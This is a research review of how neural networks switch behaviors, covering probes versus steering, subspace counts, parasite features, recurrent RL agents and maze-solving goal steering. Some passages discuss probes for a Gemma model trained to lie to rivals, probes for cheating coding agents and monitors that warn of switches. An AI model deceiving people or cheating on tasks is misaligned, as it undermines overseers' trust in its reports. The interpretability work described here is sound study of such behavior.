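Researchers can count a boundary's dimensions by finding the smallest subspace that predicts the behavior. A subspace is the set of positions reachable by moving along a few chosen directions. Cho and colleagues added directions in order of how strongly they varied with correctness, and tested a probe at each number of dimensions. The probes did best with 2 to 8 dimensions for all eleven models. For GPT-2, AUROC was 0.72 with one dimension, 0.76 with three and 0.62 with 32.

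The decline occurs because extra directions mostly add noise when labeled examples are limited, so the best subspace size partly reflects the amount of data. This size also overstates how many quantities the boundary depends on, because the best rule inside the subspace was a flat boundary between the two averages, which needs only one direction, however many were used to find it.

The other count is the smallest subspace that controls the behavior. Distributed alignment search, a common method, takes a base input and a source input and replaces part of the base's activation with the source's:

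h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base),

where P keeps only the component inside a k-dimensional subspace. Training selects the subspace whose swaps best produce the intended change, and researchers repeat this for different values of k. Cho and colleagues got the best results with 1 to 5 dimensions in the five models they tested.

They point out that steering and erasure cannot determine this number. Steering along one direction doesn't show how many others matter, and removing one direction can defeat every linear probe for a two-way label, however many dimensions the mechanism has. Wang and colleagues, whose counts for refusal appear in the first section, require control to improve up to a certain number of dimensions and then level off, both when they add the directions and when they ablate them.

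The subspace that predicts a behavior can differ from the one that controls it, because a network may compute something without using it to produce its behavior. For example, if an activation consists of two numbers that always match, and later layers use only the first, either number predicts the behavior perfectly, but changing the second has no effect.

Galeone and colleagues found that probes on layer 5 and later of Gemma 2 2B perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones. Yet steering along the difference of means made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. Another direction, whose cosine with the difference of means was only 0.11, also separated the questions almost perfectly, which means that many directions could separate them. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied conflicting instructions and found that the direction that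 best separated cases scored 0.16 on a measure of control, while an average of separately trained probes scored 0.53.

Shafran and Geva derive what control does require. For a small push v, the change in the probability of the tokens that express a behavior is approximately

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv).

Here Jv is the resulting change in every token's score, and r is 1 for the behavior's tokens and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor measures how much the push affects the output. The second is small when the behavior is already almost certain or almost impossible, and the third measures whether the push favors the behavior's tokens. The formula does not include how well v separates labeled cases. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions that affect the output, median steering performance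 improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and detection accuracy fell by only 3%.

### When the probe reads the task

If most cheating episodes come from impossible tasks, a probe for cheating may just detect impossible tasks. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly this kind of overlap can mislead researchers, using a model that is supposed to tell an ally the value of a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be detecting either.

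Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B on this game until it lied to rivals in every test. At the last layer, a truth probe fitted on ally trials scored an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, so it ranked them almost exactly backwards, as a probe for the prescribed answer would. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000. The second probe was also fitted on about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the truth from the prescribed answer. It still shows that the truth was readable at that layer despite the first probe's score.

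A good way to control for task and history when studying behavioral switches is to stop an episode, sample many continuations from that point, and compare those that switch with those that don't. The continuations share a prefix, so the activation at the end of it is the same for all of them. A probe there can estimate the chance of a switch but can't predict which continuations will switch. Researchers therefore have to probe after the texts diverge and before the behavior is visible. The new words may already reveal the outcome by then, so the probe also needs to beat a classifier that reads only the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection* follows this approach, comparing answers to the same question and including baselines for the question's difficulty and for a reader of the same text.

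The method needs prefixes that can lead to either outcome, and these may be scarce. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, eight continuations of a fixed prefix mostly had the same outcome, either refusal or non-refusal.

### When a switch point does not recur

Researchers often locate switches by keyword. A paragraph containing "wait" or "alternatively", for example, might mark the point where a model stops calculating and starts to reconsider. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 541 such points from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's work on 100 math problems. They returned to the text before each point, sampled ten new continuations, and computed a stability score:

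s = (continuations that show the behavior again) / 10.

The behavior never came back at 292 points (54%). Only 36 points scored 0.8 or more, so 93.3% were unstable by the researchers' standard. The average score was 0.167.

This matters for fitting a direction. Suppose the activation contains a behavioral component δ only when the model is committed to the behavior, which happens with probability p. If everything else averages out, the difference of means is p̄δ, where p̄ is the average of p over all the points. With p̄ = 0.167, the signal shrinks to a sixth of δ, but the noise stays the same. Keeping only the 36 stable points raises p̄ to about 0.9, which makes the signal about 5.4 times larger but leaves far fewer examples to average out the noise.

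Zhuang and colleagues used the direction to suppress needless reconsidering. On 500 test problems with a short output limit, accuracy was 42.6% when the direction was computed from all the points and 49.6% when it was computed from only the stable ones. Random selections of 36 points averaged 42.5%, so the gain did not come from using fewer points. A stricter cutoff of 0.9 did worse than 0.8 because it left too few points.

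A low score means that the outcome was largely a matter of chance given the preceding text, even if the model did reconsider in the original run. A boundary in the activations at that moment could not have determined the outcome. Filtering out low-scoring cases therefore gives a cleaner direction, but it describes the most predictable switches rather than typical ones.

### When steering takes an unused route

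An intervention can also flip a behavior through a connection the network does not normally use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen even when swaps between inputs produce exactly the predicted results.

Their argument involves two directions. A discriminative direction separates the inputs by some property, and moving the activation along a steering direction changes the output. The network does not have to connect the two. The swap in distributed alignment search reads and writes along the same directions, but a more flexible linear map can read a difference along the discriminative direction and write it along the steering direction.

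In a simplified version of one of their cases, a network adds two-digit numbers. The first number in an activation is near 1 if the sum requires carrying a one and near −1 if it doesn't, but later layers don't use it. The second number is normally near 0, but pushing it above 1 adds ten to the answer and pushing it below −1 subtracts ten. The swap multiplies the difference in the first number by a gain K and adds the result to the second. With K = 1, swapping from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64 pushes the second number to about −2 and changes the answer from 91 to 81. Switching off the carry should also give 81, but the network never used the number that the swap read.

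The theorem assumes that both directions exist and that the groups are far enough apart. K must be large enough for a swap between groups to cross the steering threshold, and small enough for a swap within a group not to. Such a K exists when

gap / spread > (max + steering threshold) / (2 × discriminative threshold).

Here *gap* is the smallest distance between a natural activation and a steering threshold, *spread* is the widest variation within a group along the discriminative direction, and *max* is the farthest that natural activations reach along the steering direction. The discriminative threshold is the smallest distance from zero to either group. In the example, suppose the first number stays within 0.1 of 1 or −1 and the second stays within 0.1 of 0. Then any K between about 0.6 and 4.5 works. The conditions are stricter for maps that only rotate the space, because a swap along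 one direction can carry over at most half the difference.

Sutter and colleagues offer only informal criteria for the separate question of whether the two directions are really unrelated. So they also tested a rule that no competent model should follow, in which women take plural verbs and men take singular ones. In Pythia 1B, a small language model, they could still train a map whose swaps made the verb's number follow the subject's gender.

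In the addition task, they found a two-dimensional subspace in Llama 3.1 8B whose swaps changed the tens digit as a carry would. They then moved activations to points throughout that subspace and recorded the answers. The natural activations separated along one diagonal, while the answers changed along the other. For a feature the model really used, the natural activations already lay in the regions that produced their outputs. Ablating the suspect subspace lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed it. (A network can sometimes compensate for a missing component, so this is strong evidence rather than proof.)

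Jalal-Kamali's direction does better on this check. Ablating it cut the natural rate of the behavior by more than half, while ablating a random direction of equal size changed nothing. A second direction, fitted on complementary items, had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the first, and ablating it had a larger effect.

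## Switches in reinforcement-learning agents with memory

Researchers can follow an agent's recurrent state as it changes from one mode to another. Many start from evidence accumulation, a model that neuroscientists use to explain decisions in animals. In this model, a running total of evidence rises until it reaches a threshold, and the animal then acts. Clearer evidence makes the total rise faster, so the animal acts sooner.

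If a trained agent worked this way, its activation boundary would be simple, a fixed level along one direction of the recurrent state. Recordings could test the model by checking whether activity climbs at different rates before early and late actions but is at the same level whenever the agent acts.

### When to leave a patch

Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained 12 agents to collect rewards in a simulated world with two patches. Each step inside a patch gives about 1% less reward than the one before, and entering one patch restores the other to its full value. The agent has to decide when to leave a shrinking reward and travel, without any reward on the way, to the other patch. On average the agents left after 122 steps, when the reward had fallen to about 30% of its initial value, and took 58 steps to reach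 the other patch. They stayed longer when the patches were farther apart, as the best strategy requires. Once the researchers accounted for the agents' discounting of later rewards, the average leaving time was within one step of the optimum.

The agents' recurrent layer was a 256-unit LSTM, a common type that uses learned gates to control what it remembers. The researchers analyzed one agent in detail, sorting its 3,790 patch visits into four groups from earliest to latest departure. In one example unit, activity climbed more steeply on visits that ended sooner. The difference was significant for 19 consecutive steps soon after the agent entered the patch, long before a typical departure. The same pattern appeared along a principal component (a direction along which the recorded activations vary a lot) that accounted for 14% of the variance in the layer.

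These results weakly support the first half of the prediction. Twenty steps after entry, the correlation between the unit's slope and the departure group was −0.12, so the slope explained about 1.4% of the variation. The researchers also chose the component after exploring the data and finding that it showed the effects they were looking for, so these results aren't independent confirmation.

The second half of the prediction failed. Activity along the component at exit differed between every pair of groups except the two that left latest. In the example unit, the latest group differed from the other three. So neither measure has a single level that marks the moment of leaving.

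The level also depended on the distance between patches. When patches were farther apart, activity changed more between entry and exit but did not climb more slowly. In the accumulation model, this would mean that a longer journey raises the threshold. The boundary could still be flat if another direction in the recurrent state stored the distance between patches, just as a fixed threshold could still hold for cheating coding agents if their starting level were stored. The analysis did not test for such a direction.

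All of this evidence is correlational. The agent also sampled its movements from distributions the network computed, so chance may explain some of the variation in leaving times. Wispinski and colleagues caution that their results do not establish that the agent accumulates evidence.

### Deciding which way the dots are moving

*Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (Wispinski, Stone and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case of accumulation, using a task from research on monkeys. Agents watched a video of seven dots. On each frame, each dot either moved in the trial's true direction or jumped to a random place. The agent could answer "left" or "right", or wait for more frames. Its network passed the images through a visual layer into 128 LSTM units.

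The agents answered 93.3% of trials correctly. A hand-built model that used only one step of motion got 80.3% right, and one that added up three steps got 89.1%, so the agents seemed to combine evidence over time. Recordings supported this, because activity in 73% of the LSTM units built up at a rate that depended on how clear the motion was. When the researchers aligned the trials to the moment of response, some units appeared to reach a common activity level at that moment. A level that fell as the trial went on fit the data best, so anyone inferring a decision from these units would need to know the elapsed time as well as the activity.

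The researchers also trained a linear probe on the whole layer's activity at the moment of response, then applied it to every earlier step. The probe estimated the log-odds that the agent would answer "right" rather than "left". If the prediction reversed before the response, this suggested that the agent had changed its mind. To avoid counting noise, they counted a reversal only if the log-odds had been at least 10 past their usual starting value, toward the answer the agent did not finally give, for at least four consecutive steps. These reversals were more common when the motion was noisy, and they corrected mistakes more often than they introduced them.

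One direction was therefore enough to read which answer the agent favored. But the researchers did not push the activity across the probe's hyperplane, so they did not test whether crossing it changes the answer. The agent also waits on either side of the hyperplane until it responds. A second version of the task made some reversals visible in behavior. Ten agents had to touch one of two targets with a simulated arm, and they sometimes started toward one and then turned to the other.

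### The same behavior without a running total

Wispinski and colleagues also trained nine agents with an ordinary layer in place of the LSTM. These agents saw the four most recent frames but could not keep a running total over a longer period. They still learned the task faster than the recurrent agents and beat the one-step benchmark of 80.3%. Their accuracy and response times depended on motion clarity in much the same way as those of the recurrent agents.

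In the agent without memory, network activity changed only on the single step before a response, rather than building up over earlier steps. The researchers concluded that these agents wait for one extreme sample and act on it, a strategy called extrema detection.

Waiting for one extreme sample and adding up samples are hard to tell apart because both strategies make an agent faster and more accurate on easy trials. Suppose each sample of motion is a number with a standard deviation of 1, and its average is 0.5 when the dots move right and −0.5 when they move left. An agent that guesses from the sign of one sample is correct 69% of the time. An agent that waits for a sample above 2 or below −2 is correct 91.5% of the time and needs about 14 samples on average. If the motion is clearer, with an average of 1, the same agent is correct 99% of the time after about 6 samples. An agent that adds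 up the samples can reach 91.5% accuracy in the noisier case after only about 4.

Fitting an accumulation model to the choices and response times of the agent without memory could produce a plausible threshold for a running total, even though the network keeps no such total. The agent's boundary applies to the current input. Nothing in the agent gradually approaches this boundary, so recordings would give no warning of the response until the decisive frame arrived. If the agent did keep a running total, recordings could show it nearing the threshold before the switch.

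An agent could produce this behavior without a sharp boundary. If its probability of responding rose gradually with the evidence and it sampled an action at each step, it would still respond sooner when the evidence was clear. This can't explain the dot-watching agents, which always took their most probable action during testing, but it could explain agents that sample their actions. A threshold inferred from behavior is therefore a hypothesis about the activations, and testing it requires recording the activations or intervening on them.

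### Two regimes in agents that follow a smell

Some agents switch between patterns of activity that a single rising quantity describes poorly. Singh, van Breugel and colleagues trained agents to find the source of an odor that drifts on the wind in separate puffs (*Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes*, 2021). At each step, an agent receives only the odor concentration at its position and two numbers for the wind, then chooses how far to turn and how fast to move. During training, the wind changes direction about every three seconds. The researchers trained 14 networks, each with 64 recurrent units, and analyzed the best five.

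They divided the agents' behavior into three modes, mainly by the time since the agent last met the odor. While tracking, an agent meets a puff at least every half second and moves quickly toward the source. After about half a second without odor, it is recovering and makes large sweeps, usually across the wind. After 1.0 to 1.5 seconds, depending on the agent, it counts as lost and usually circles or weaves.

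Five to eight principal components captured 90% of the variance in the recurrent state. In that space, tracking corresponded to a funnel-shaped pattern. In four of the five agents, being lost corresponded to a limit cycle, a closed loop that the state follows repeatedly and returns to after a small disturbance. Each loop took 0.7 to 1.1 seconds. Recovering corresponded to a shapeless region between the two. Singh and colleagues looked for fixed points, states that would not change if the network kept running, and found none, so an agent can have recognizable modes without a fixed point for each.

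In four of the five agents, the recurrent state took longer to reach the lost regime after the agent left the plume than to reach the tracking regime after the agent came back. Singh and colleagues located the tracking regime by averaging the recurrent state over the last second of successful episodes, and the lost regime by averaging it over the last second of episodes in which the agent strayed out of bounds. They counted the state as having entered a regime once its distance from that regime's average fell below half the distance between the two averages. Flies show a similar asymmetry, taking about twice as long to start casting across the wind after losing an odor as to surge upwind after finding one.

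The asymmetry makes sense for this task because one puff is good evidence that the plume is near, while short gaps between puffs are normal even inside the plume, so only a longer gap is good evidence that the agent has left it. Slow memory could produce these unequal delays without any bistability, and the networks did have slow memory. Most signals faded within about 12 steps, or half a second, but the slowest in each network faded over 57 to 117 steps.

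These results do not establish an activation boundary. Singh and colleagues drew the edges of the regimes at places where the agent's actions need not change. They also defined the modes largely by the time since the last odor, and the recurrent state encodes that time. The modes would therefore occupy different parts of the space even if the network responded smoothly to passing time. The 5 to 8 dimensions describe the path of the activity, not a boundary between tracking and searching. The evidence is all correlational, because the researchers did not alter the recurrent state to see whether behavior changed.

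### How a missing reward moves the state into another region

*A neural-astrocyte architecture implements a hybrid automaton for evidence accumulation* gives a more complete account of a switch. Its agent has two recurrent networks, a fast one that represents neurons and a slow one modeled on astrocytes, which are non-neuronal brain cells that act over seconds to minutes.

On each trial, the fast network receives a point on a circle, stores it through a delay and then reaches for a target. One of four hidden rules determines the target, such as the same point or the opposite one. The slow network selects a rule, and this selection rescales the fast network's connections so that the fast network carries out that rule. The environment changes the correct rule after 3 to 25 trials without signaling the change. The slow network's only feedback is the rewards, which are unreliable. The correct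 rule earns a reward on 90% of trials in the easiest version and 48% in the hardest.

Leaving out a noise term, the slow network's state h changes from one trial to the next by the rule

h′ = (1 − τ)h + τ(W tanh(h) + V o + b),

where τ sets how fast the state can change, o encodes the last choice and whether it earned a reward, and training fixes W, V and b. As long as the same choice keeps producing the same outcome, o stays constant. It then acts as a setting that determines where the state will end up.

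Suppose the agent has been choosing rule 1 and earning rewards. Its state follows a limit cycle inside region 1, the set of states for which the readout picks rule 1. When a trial then earns nothing, the new value of o replaces that limit cycle with one in a different region, say region 2. The state is still in region 1, so the agent chooses rule 1 again. With each further unrewarded trial, the state drifts closer to the new limit cycle. In the plotted example, the agent kept its old choice for three trials before the state crossed into the next region.

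Once the state has crossed, the readout selects rule 2. This choice becomes part of o, so the dynamics change a second time. If rule 2 earns a reward, the state settles into the rewarded limit cycle in region 2. Each change of rule involves two bifurcations (qualitative changes in where a system settles), one before the crossing and one after. A reward that arrives before the crossing restores the original limit cycle, so one unlucky trial does not necessarily cause a switch.

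The agent should persist longer with a rule when a missing reward is weaker evidence against it. When following the correct rule earns a reward 90% of the time, following each wrong rule earns one about 3% of the time, so a missing reward is 9.7 times as likely under a wrong rule as under the correct one. When the correct rule earns a reward only 48% of the time, the ratio is 1.6, and a missing reward provides about a fifth as much evidence, measured in log-odds.

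The researchers trained 100 networks and found the corresponding pattern. When rewards were reliable, the networks switched after an almost fixed number of unrewarded trials. When rewards were less reliable, the networks persisted longer and the timing of their switches varied more. In these noisier environments, the state also moved more slowly after a missing reward, so it needed more trials to reach the boundary. The time to a switch therefore depended on both how fast the state moved and how far it was from the boundary.

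The networks usually tried the four rules in a fixed cycle, but where several regions met, a small difference could change which rule came next. In one run, the state stayed in its old region for an extra trial and then landed just inside the third region instead of the second.

By construction, this agent changes its choice only when its state crosses a boundary, so only the mechanism that produces the crossing needed evidence. The researchers held the choice and reward inputs at fixed values and observed where the state went, which is a causal test of how the inputs affect the state. They did not push the state itself across a boundary or ablate any direction. They plotted the regions in a low-dimensional projection but did not determine how many dimensions the boundaries need. Because the readout has a nonlinear layer, the boundaries can bend in ways that no single direction and threshold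 would describe.

### Kick neurons

In that agent, a missing reward starts the switch. Random noise can also start one, as Torre, Viscione and colleagues found in networks trained without reinforcement learning (*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, 2025). They trained recurrent networks to imitate hidden Markov models, which jump randomly between a few hidden states and emit symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. The simplest hidden Markov model had two states and a 5% chance of jumping at each step. One state emitted the first of three symbols 99% of the time, and the other emitted the third equally often.

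The networks that the researchers analyzed most closely had 150 recurrent units, and their only input was noise, in the form of 100 new random numbers at every step. When the researchers switched off the noise, a network's activity settled to a single fixed point from every starting point they tried, rather than to a separate one for each hidden state, as one might expect. With the noise on, the activity went around a closed orbit in one direction. It moved slowly along two stretches of the orbit, one for each of the two common symbols, and quickly between them.

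Torre and colleagues divided the orbit according to how long the network would take, on average, to change its most likely symbol. In the slow stretches, this took more than 8 steps. Next came what they call a kick-zone, where it took between 2 and 8, and then the fast transition. Some groups of neurons add up the incoming noise and connect to a small set of "kick neurons" that start the transition. The researchers confirmed this role with causal interventions on the network.

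Such a switch happens at a random time but follows a predictable path. While the activity is in a slow stretch, the time of the next switch is hard to predict. Once the activity enters the kick-zone, a switch is probably only a few steps away. A monitor trained to recognize that zone could therefore give only a short warning.

Two principal components are enough to show the basic orbit. Networks that imitated three fully connected states, or four states in a ring, combined several such orbits, each joining a pair of slow regions. But when the researchers divided the range between the two original states into up to five steps, the networks added no new slow regions. They produced the intermediate probabilities by changing how the readout lined up with the orbit. The number of distinct modes in a network's output can therefore differ from the number of regions in its activations.

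### Transplanting a converged state

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct interventions on a reinforcement-learning agent in this group. The agents had to find a goal in a 10-by-10 maze while seeing only the 3-by-3 block of squares around them. Each time an agent reached the goal, the environment made it try the same maze again without resetting its recurrent state. An agent typically explored for about 250 steps before it settled on an efficient route and repeated it.

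Once an agent had settled, its recurrent state followed a limit cycle. When the researchers disturbed the state or the agent's position, the activity soon returned to the same cycle. They found such cycles in the mazes and in several video games, with three recurrent architectures and two training methods. Each cycle therefore seems to have a basin of attraction around it, so a small disturbance does not make the agent abandon its route.

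Li and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis to find out which part of the state mattered. This method finds a direction in the recurrent state and a feature of the agent's route that rise and fall together as closely as possible, then repeats the search for further pairs. In the trained agents, the correlation stayed above 0.7 for the first ten pairs. In a control that used states from an untrained network forced to produce the same actions, the correlation dropped sharply after the third pair.

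In the maze agents with a GRU (a type of recurrent layer similar to an LSTM), they then took the state of an agent that had already settled and used it as the starting memory for a new run. They also tried versions in which they replaced some of the dimensions with random values:

| Recurrent state at the start | Most common time to settle |
|---|---|
| Empty memory | about 250 steps |
| Complete state from a settled agent | about 50 steps |
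| Top correlated dimensions kept, the rest randomized | about 50 steps |
| Top correlated dimensions randomized, the rest kept | about 250 steps |

The transplanted state let the agent skip most of its exploration. The last two rows show that this benefit depends on the top correlated dimensions and that the others contribute little. Randomizing the top dimensions, a small part of the state, removed the whole gain, while randomizing most of the state did no visible harm. The loss therefore can't be explained by damage that would follow from randomizing any part of the state.

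This is causal evidence that a subspace of the recurrent state controls whether the agent explores or goes straight to the goal, but it is weaker evidence that the boundary is low-dimensional. The comparison separates the top dimensions from the rest at only one cutoff, so it does not show how few dimensions would be enough. The ten strong correlations also suggest that a settled state holds much more than one or two numbers.

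The transplant also jumps straight from an empty memory to a settled one, so it does not show where between them the agent changes from exploring to exploiting, or whether that change is abrupt. Starting agents from a series of intermediate states and plotting how long they take to settle would help answer both questions.

Another problem is that the transplanted state contains the route through that maze. An agent that knows the route has no reason to explore, so the experiment cannot show whether the transplant switched the agent's mode or only gave it the route. Changing an agent's goal while leaving its knowledge of the maze intact would come closer to isolating the switch.

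## Changing which goal a navigating agent pursues

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, changed where an agent went without impairing its ability to navigate. The agent is a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in randomly generated mazes. At every step, its network receives a picture of the whole maze and computes a probability for each of the four moves and for staying put. The network has no recurrent state, so it can't store a goal between steps. The mouse's destination can therefore change only if the picture changes, the random draw of moves takes it somewhere new, or someone intervenes on the network.

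### The cheese and the corner

Other researchers had trained the network on 100,000 mazes in which the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so heading for the cheese was almost the same as heading for the corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes fetched it and sometimes went toward the corner. This is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) also describes a maze-trained network that tended to head for the top right, even without an explicit goal.

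The two goals conflict at a fork where the path to the cheese leaves the path to the corner. In about 5,200 mazes with such a fork, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues could predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from the distance between the cheese and the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese as any of these grew. Leaving out the distance to the corner reduced the accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than a percentage point. An earlier post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, 2023), shows the agent making a four-square detour for cheese near the corner in one maze and not making a two-square detour for cheese farther from the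 corner in another.

This prediction rule is a flat boundary in the space of three maze distances, not in activation space. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found an equally compact description of other agents' choices. They trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes, then put them in new mazes with two objects each. They gave every object a score and modeled the probability of choosing A over B as sigmoid(score of A − score of B). In 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fit, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. An attraction learned in a first stage of training also persisted through a second stage with a different goal. The scores describe only behavior, and a network could make these choices with or without a simple boundary in its activations.

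### One activation out of 32,768

About halfway through the mouse's network, the activation consists of 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly follows the layout of the maze. Channel 55 has positive values where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues looked at the channels and found ten more that track the cheese.

The researchers tested these channels by replacing the values in all eleven with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, this should change the agent's behavior only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, plus a little other information that affects behavior.

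The researchers then set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for targets near the route from the bottom-left starting square to the top-right corner.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and aimed the edit at each square of a maze in turn. Their score for a target is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the n moves on the shortest path to it:

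(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

On 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. The score is a typical probability per step, not an arrival rate. On a ten-step path, 0.647 corresponds to a 1.3% chance of reaching the target without a wrong move or a pause, and 0.695 to a 2.6% chance. The agent can also arrive by a less direct route, which the score does not count.

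Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits outside the eleven channels. A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that real cheese produces a natural pattern across a channel, while the edit produces a single spike.

A commenter on the post asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. A reply counted changing that belief as one way of retargeting the motivation. The distinction matters for activation boundaries because moving the apparent cheese changes the agent's destination, just as moving the real cheese would, but doesn't necessarily affect whatever makes the network favor the cheese or the corner. The edited agent's behavior fits this reading, since it sometimes ignored the edited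 location much as it sometimes ignores real cheese. Each destination also needs an edit at a different grid position, so we can't infer much about how many dimensions separate the two goals from the fact that each edit changes only one number.

### Pushing toward one goal or away from the other

Mini and colleagues also built steering vectors. Their cheese vector is the activation with the cheese in the maze minus the activation without it, both recorded with the mouse on its starting square. Subtracting this vector at every step made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the fork. Using random numbers of similar size instead made its moves somewhat incoherent. They built a second vector by altering the maze so that its paths reached farther into the top-right corner, and adding it made the agent more likely to head there.

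Reversing the interventions had almost no effect. Adding the cheese vector did not make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it avoid the corner. If a boundary divided a single direction between "corner" and "cheese", pushing the other way should have had the opposite effect, at least in mazes where the agent normally chose the less favored goal. These results are evidence against a single shared axis, although a boundary that combines several directions could still exist.

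The team proposes that subtracting the cheese vector hides the cheese at one location from the network, while strengthening the signal has no effect because the network already detects the cheese. Consistent with this, a cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The explanation is incomplete, because in some mazes the steered agent behaved differently from an agent in the same maze with no cheese.

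### Several goals in the same channels

Members of the team soon applied similar vectors to the language model GPT-2 XL. Later work studied navigating agents with several goals in succession. In the game Heist, an agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks on the way to a gem. The same channels in the agent's network responded to all four items, at different levels, and no item had its own channels.

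Strongly negative activations marked the regions the agent still had to visit. When it collected an item, the activations around that item rose toward zero. Over one episode, the average of one channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Setting the activations in a region to zero made the agent avoid that region, even though the path there was open. In a cross-shaped maze, zeroing three regions sent the agent to the remaining one in every test. When the items swapped places, the agent still avoided the zeroed regions, so the signal marked places rather than particular items. Zero is within the normal range for these activations, so setting them to zero gives better evidence of how the network ordinarily works than setting them to an extreme value would.

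A cruder intervention also worked. Adding the same constant to every activation in a layer moves the whole activation along a single direction. In a maze without locks, the agent's first target depended on the constant:

| Constant added | −5.8 | 0 | +4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common first target | red key (52%) | blue key (93%) | green key (94%) |

A single line through activation space therefore crosses regions for three different goals. Steering vectors built for particular items, like those used on the mouse, were much less effective.

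The agent's activations do not move along this line when it changes goals by itself. Collecting a key raises the values around that key, while the constant raises or lowers values everywhere. The order along the line also differs from the order in the game, where red comes last, because blue lies between red and green on the line. When the shift was applied in an earlier layer, the agent took the red key first most often at a small positive value, +0.30. The constant may therefore act through a mechanism the network does not normally use.

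### Measuring the distance to a boundary

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, measured how far an activation has to move before an agent turns away from its goal. Their agents reach cheese in an open 11-by-11 grid. The researchers recorded a layer's activation h, reflected the cheese to the opposite side of the mouse, and recorded the new activation h_mirror. They then found the smallest s for which

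h′ = h + s(h_mirror − h)

made the agent's top-ranked move something other than a step toward the cheese's actual position. At s = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at s = 1 it is exactly the activation for the reflected cheese. The boundary therefore lies between two activations that the network produces by itself, which was not guaranteed for the edits to the mouse's network.

The distance depended on the side from which the mouse approached. Elliott and colleagues had already identified certain directions by analyzing the weights to estimate how a layer's effective complexity changes when particular starting positions become more common. In 79 networks trained with the cheese placed anywhere, approaches from these directions needed a larger s, by an average of between 0.07 and 0.08 in the later layers. The comparison used only positions where the network already moved toward the cheese,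 so the difference was not visible in its normal choices.

The asymmetry in steering persisted to the end of training, although by then the weight analysis identified special directions in only 2 of 97 networks. Elliott and colleagues suspect that the asymmetry has several components that change separately. This would describe how the network is organized, but it would not establish how many dimensions an activation boundary has. Each measurement of s finds one crossing on one line, and a different position of mouse and cheese gives a different line. To find out whether a single flat surface can describe the boundary, researchers would have to fit one to the crossings and test it on new positions.

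### Activations and weights in a survival game

Steering an agent's activations failed to change its goal in a more complicated game. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a transformer with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Linear probes on its activations predicted which achievement it would complete next, which item it would gather or craft, and which square it would interact with. Probes trained on the raw observation did just as well. Steering along the probes' directions did not make the agent pursue other goals.

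Changing the agent's weights made it pursue a different goal. The researcher trained copies of the agent further on new rewards, such as one given only for killing cows, with a penalty that kept most weights near their old values. Copying only the 500 to 50,000 most-changed weights (0.01% to 1% of the total) into the original agent was enough to match the fully retrained agent's performance on the new reward. In most cases, copying in the weights for two goals together made the agent pursue both.

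The post concludes that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals and does not appear to represent its goals explicitly. The failed steering is weak evidence against explicit goal representations, because a direction that predicts a behavior often fails to control it. The comparison between activations and weights is also uneven, because the transplanted weights came from 50 million further steps of training on the desired reward, while the steering vectors came from probes not trained to change behavior. An agent with transplanted weights computes a different function, so its new behavior does not show that the original network has an activation boundary between the two goals.

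### Two routes from the same activation

Steering can fail for a more basic reason, which Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) isolated in *Policy Gradient Steering* using a small grid with two routes to a goal. Their agent, which has no memory and samples its moves, took the upper route 43% of the time. They tried to raise this figure by steering with the difference between mean activations from upper-route and lower-route runs, but the agent then took the upper route 41% of the time.

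At the fork, the agent sees the same picture whichever way it is about to go, so its activation h is also the same, and the difference is h − h = 0. Averaging over whole runs gives a nonzero vector, but only because of squares the agent reaches after it has chosen. The cheese vector avoided this problem because it came from comparing two different pictures.

Poupart and colleagues instead asked which change in the activation would make the rewarded moves more probable. For runs sampled from the agent itself, their vector is the average of

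(G − b) × ∇ log π(a | o),

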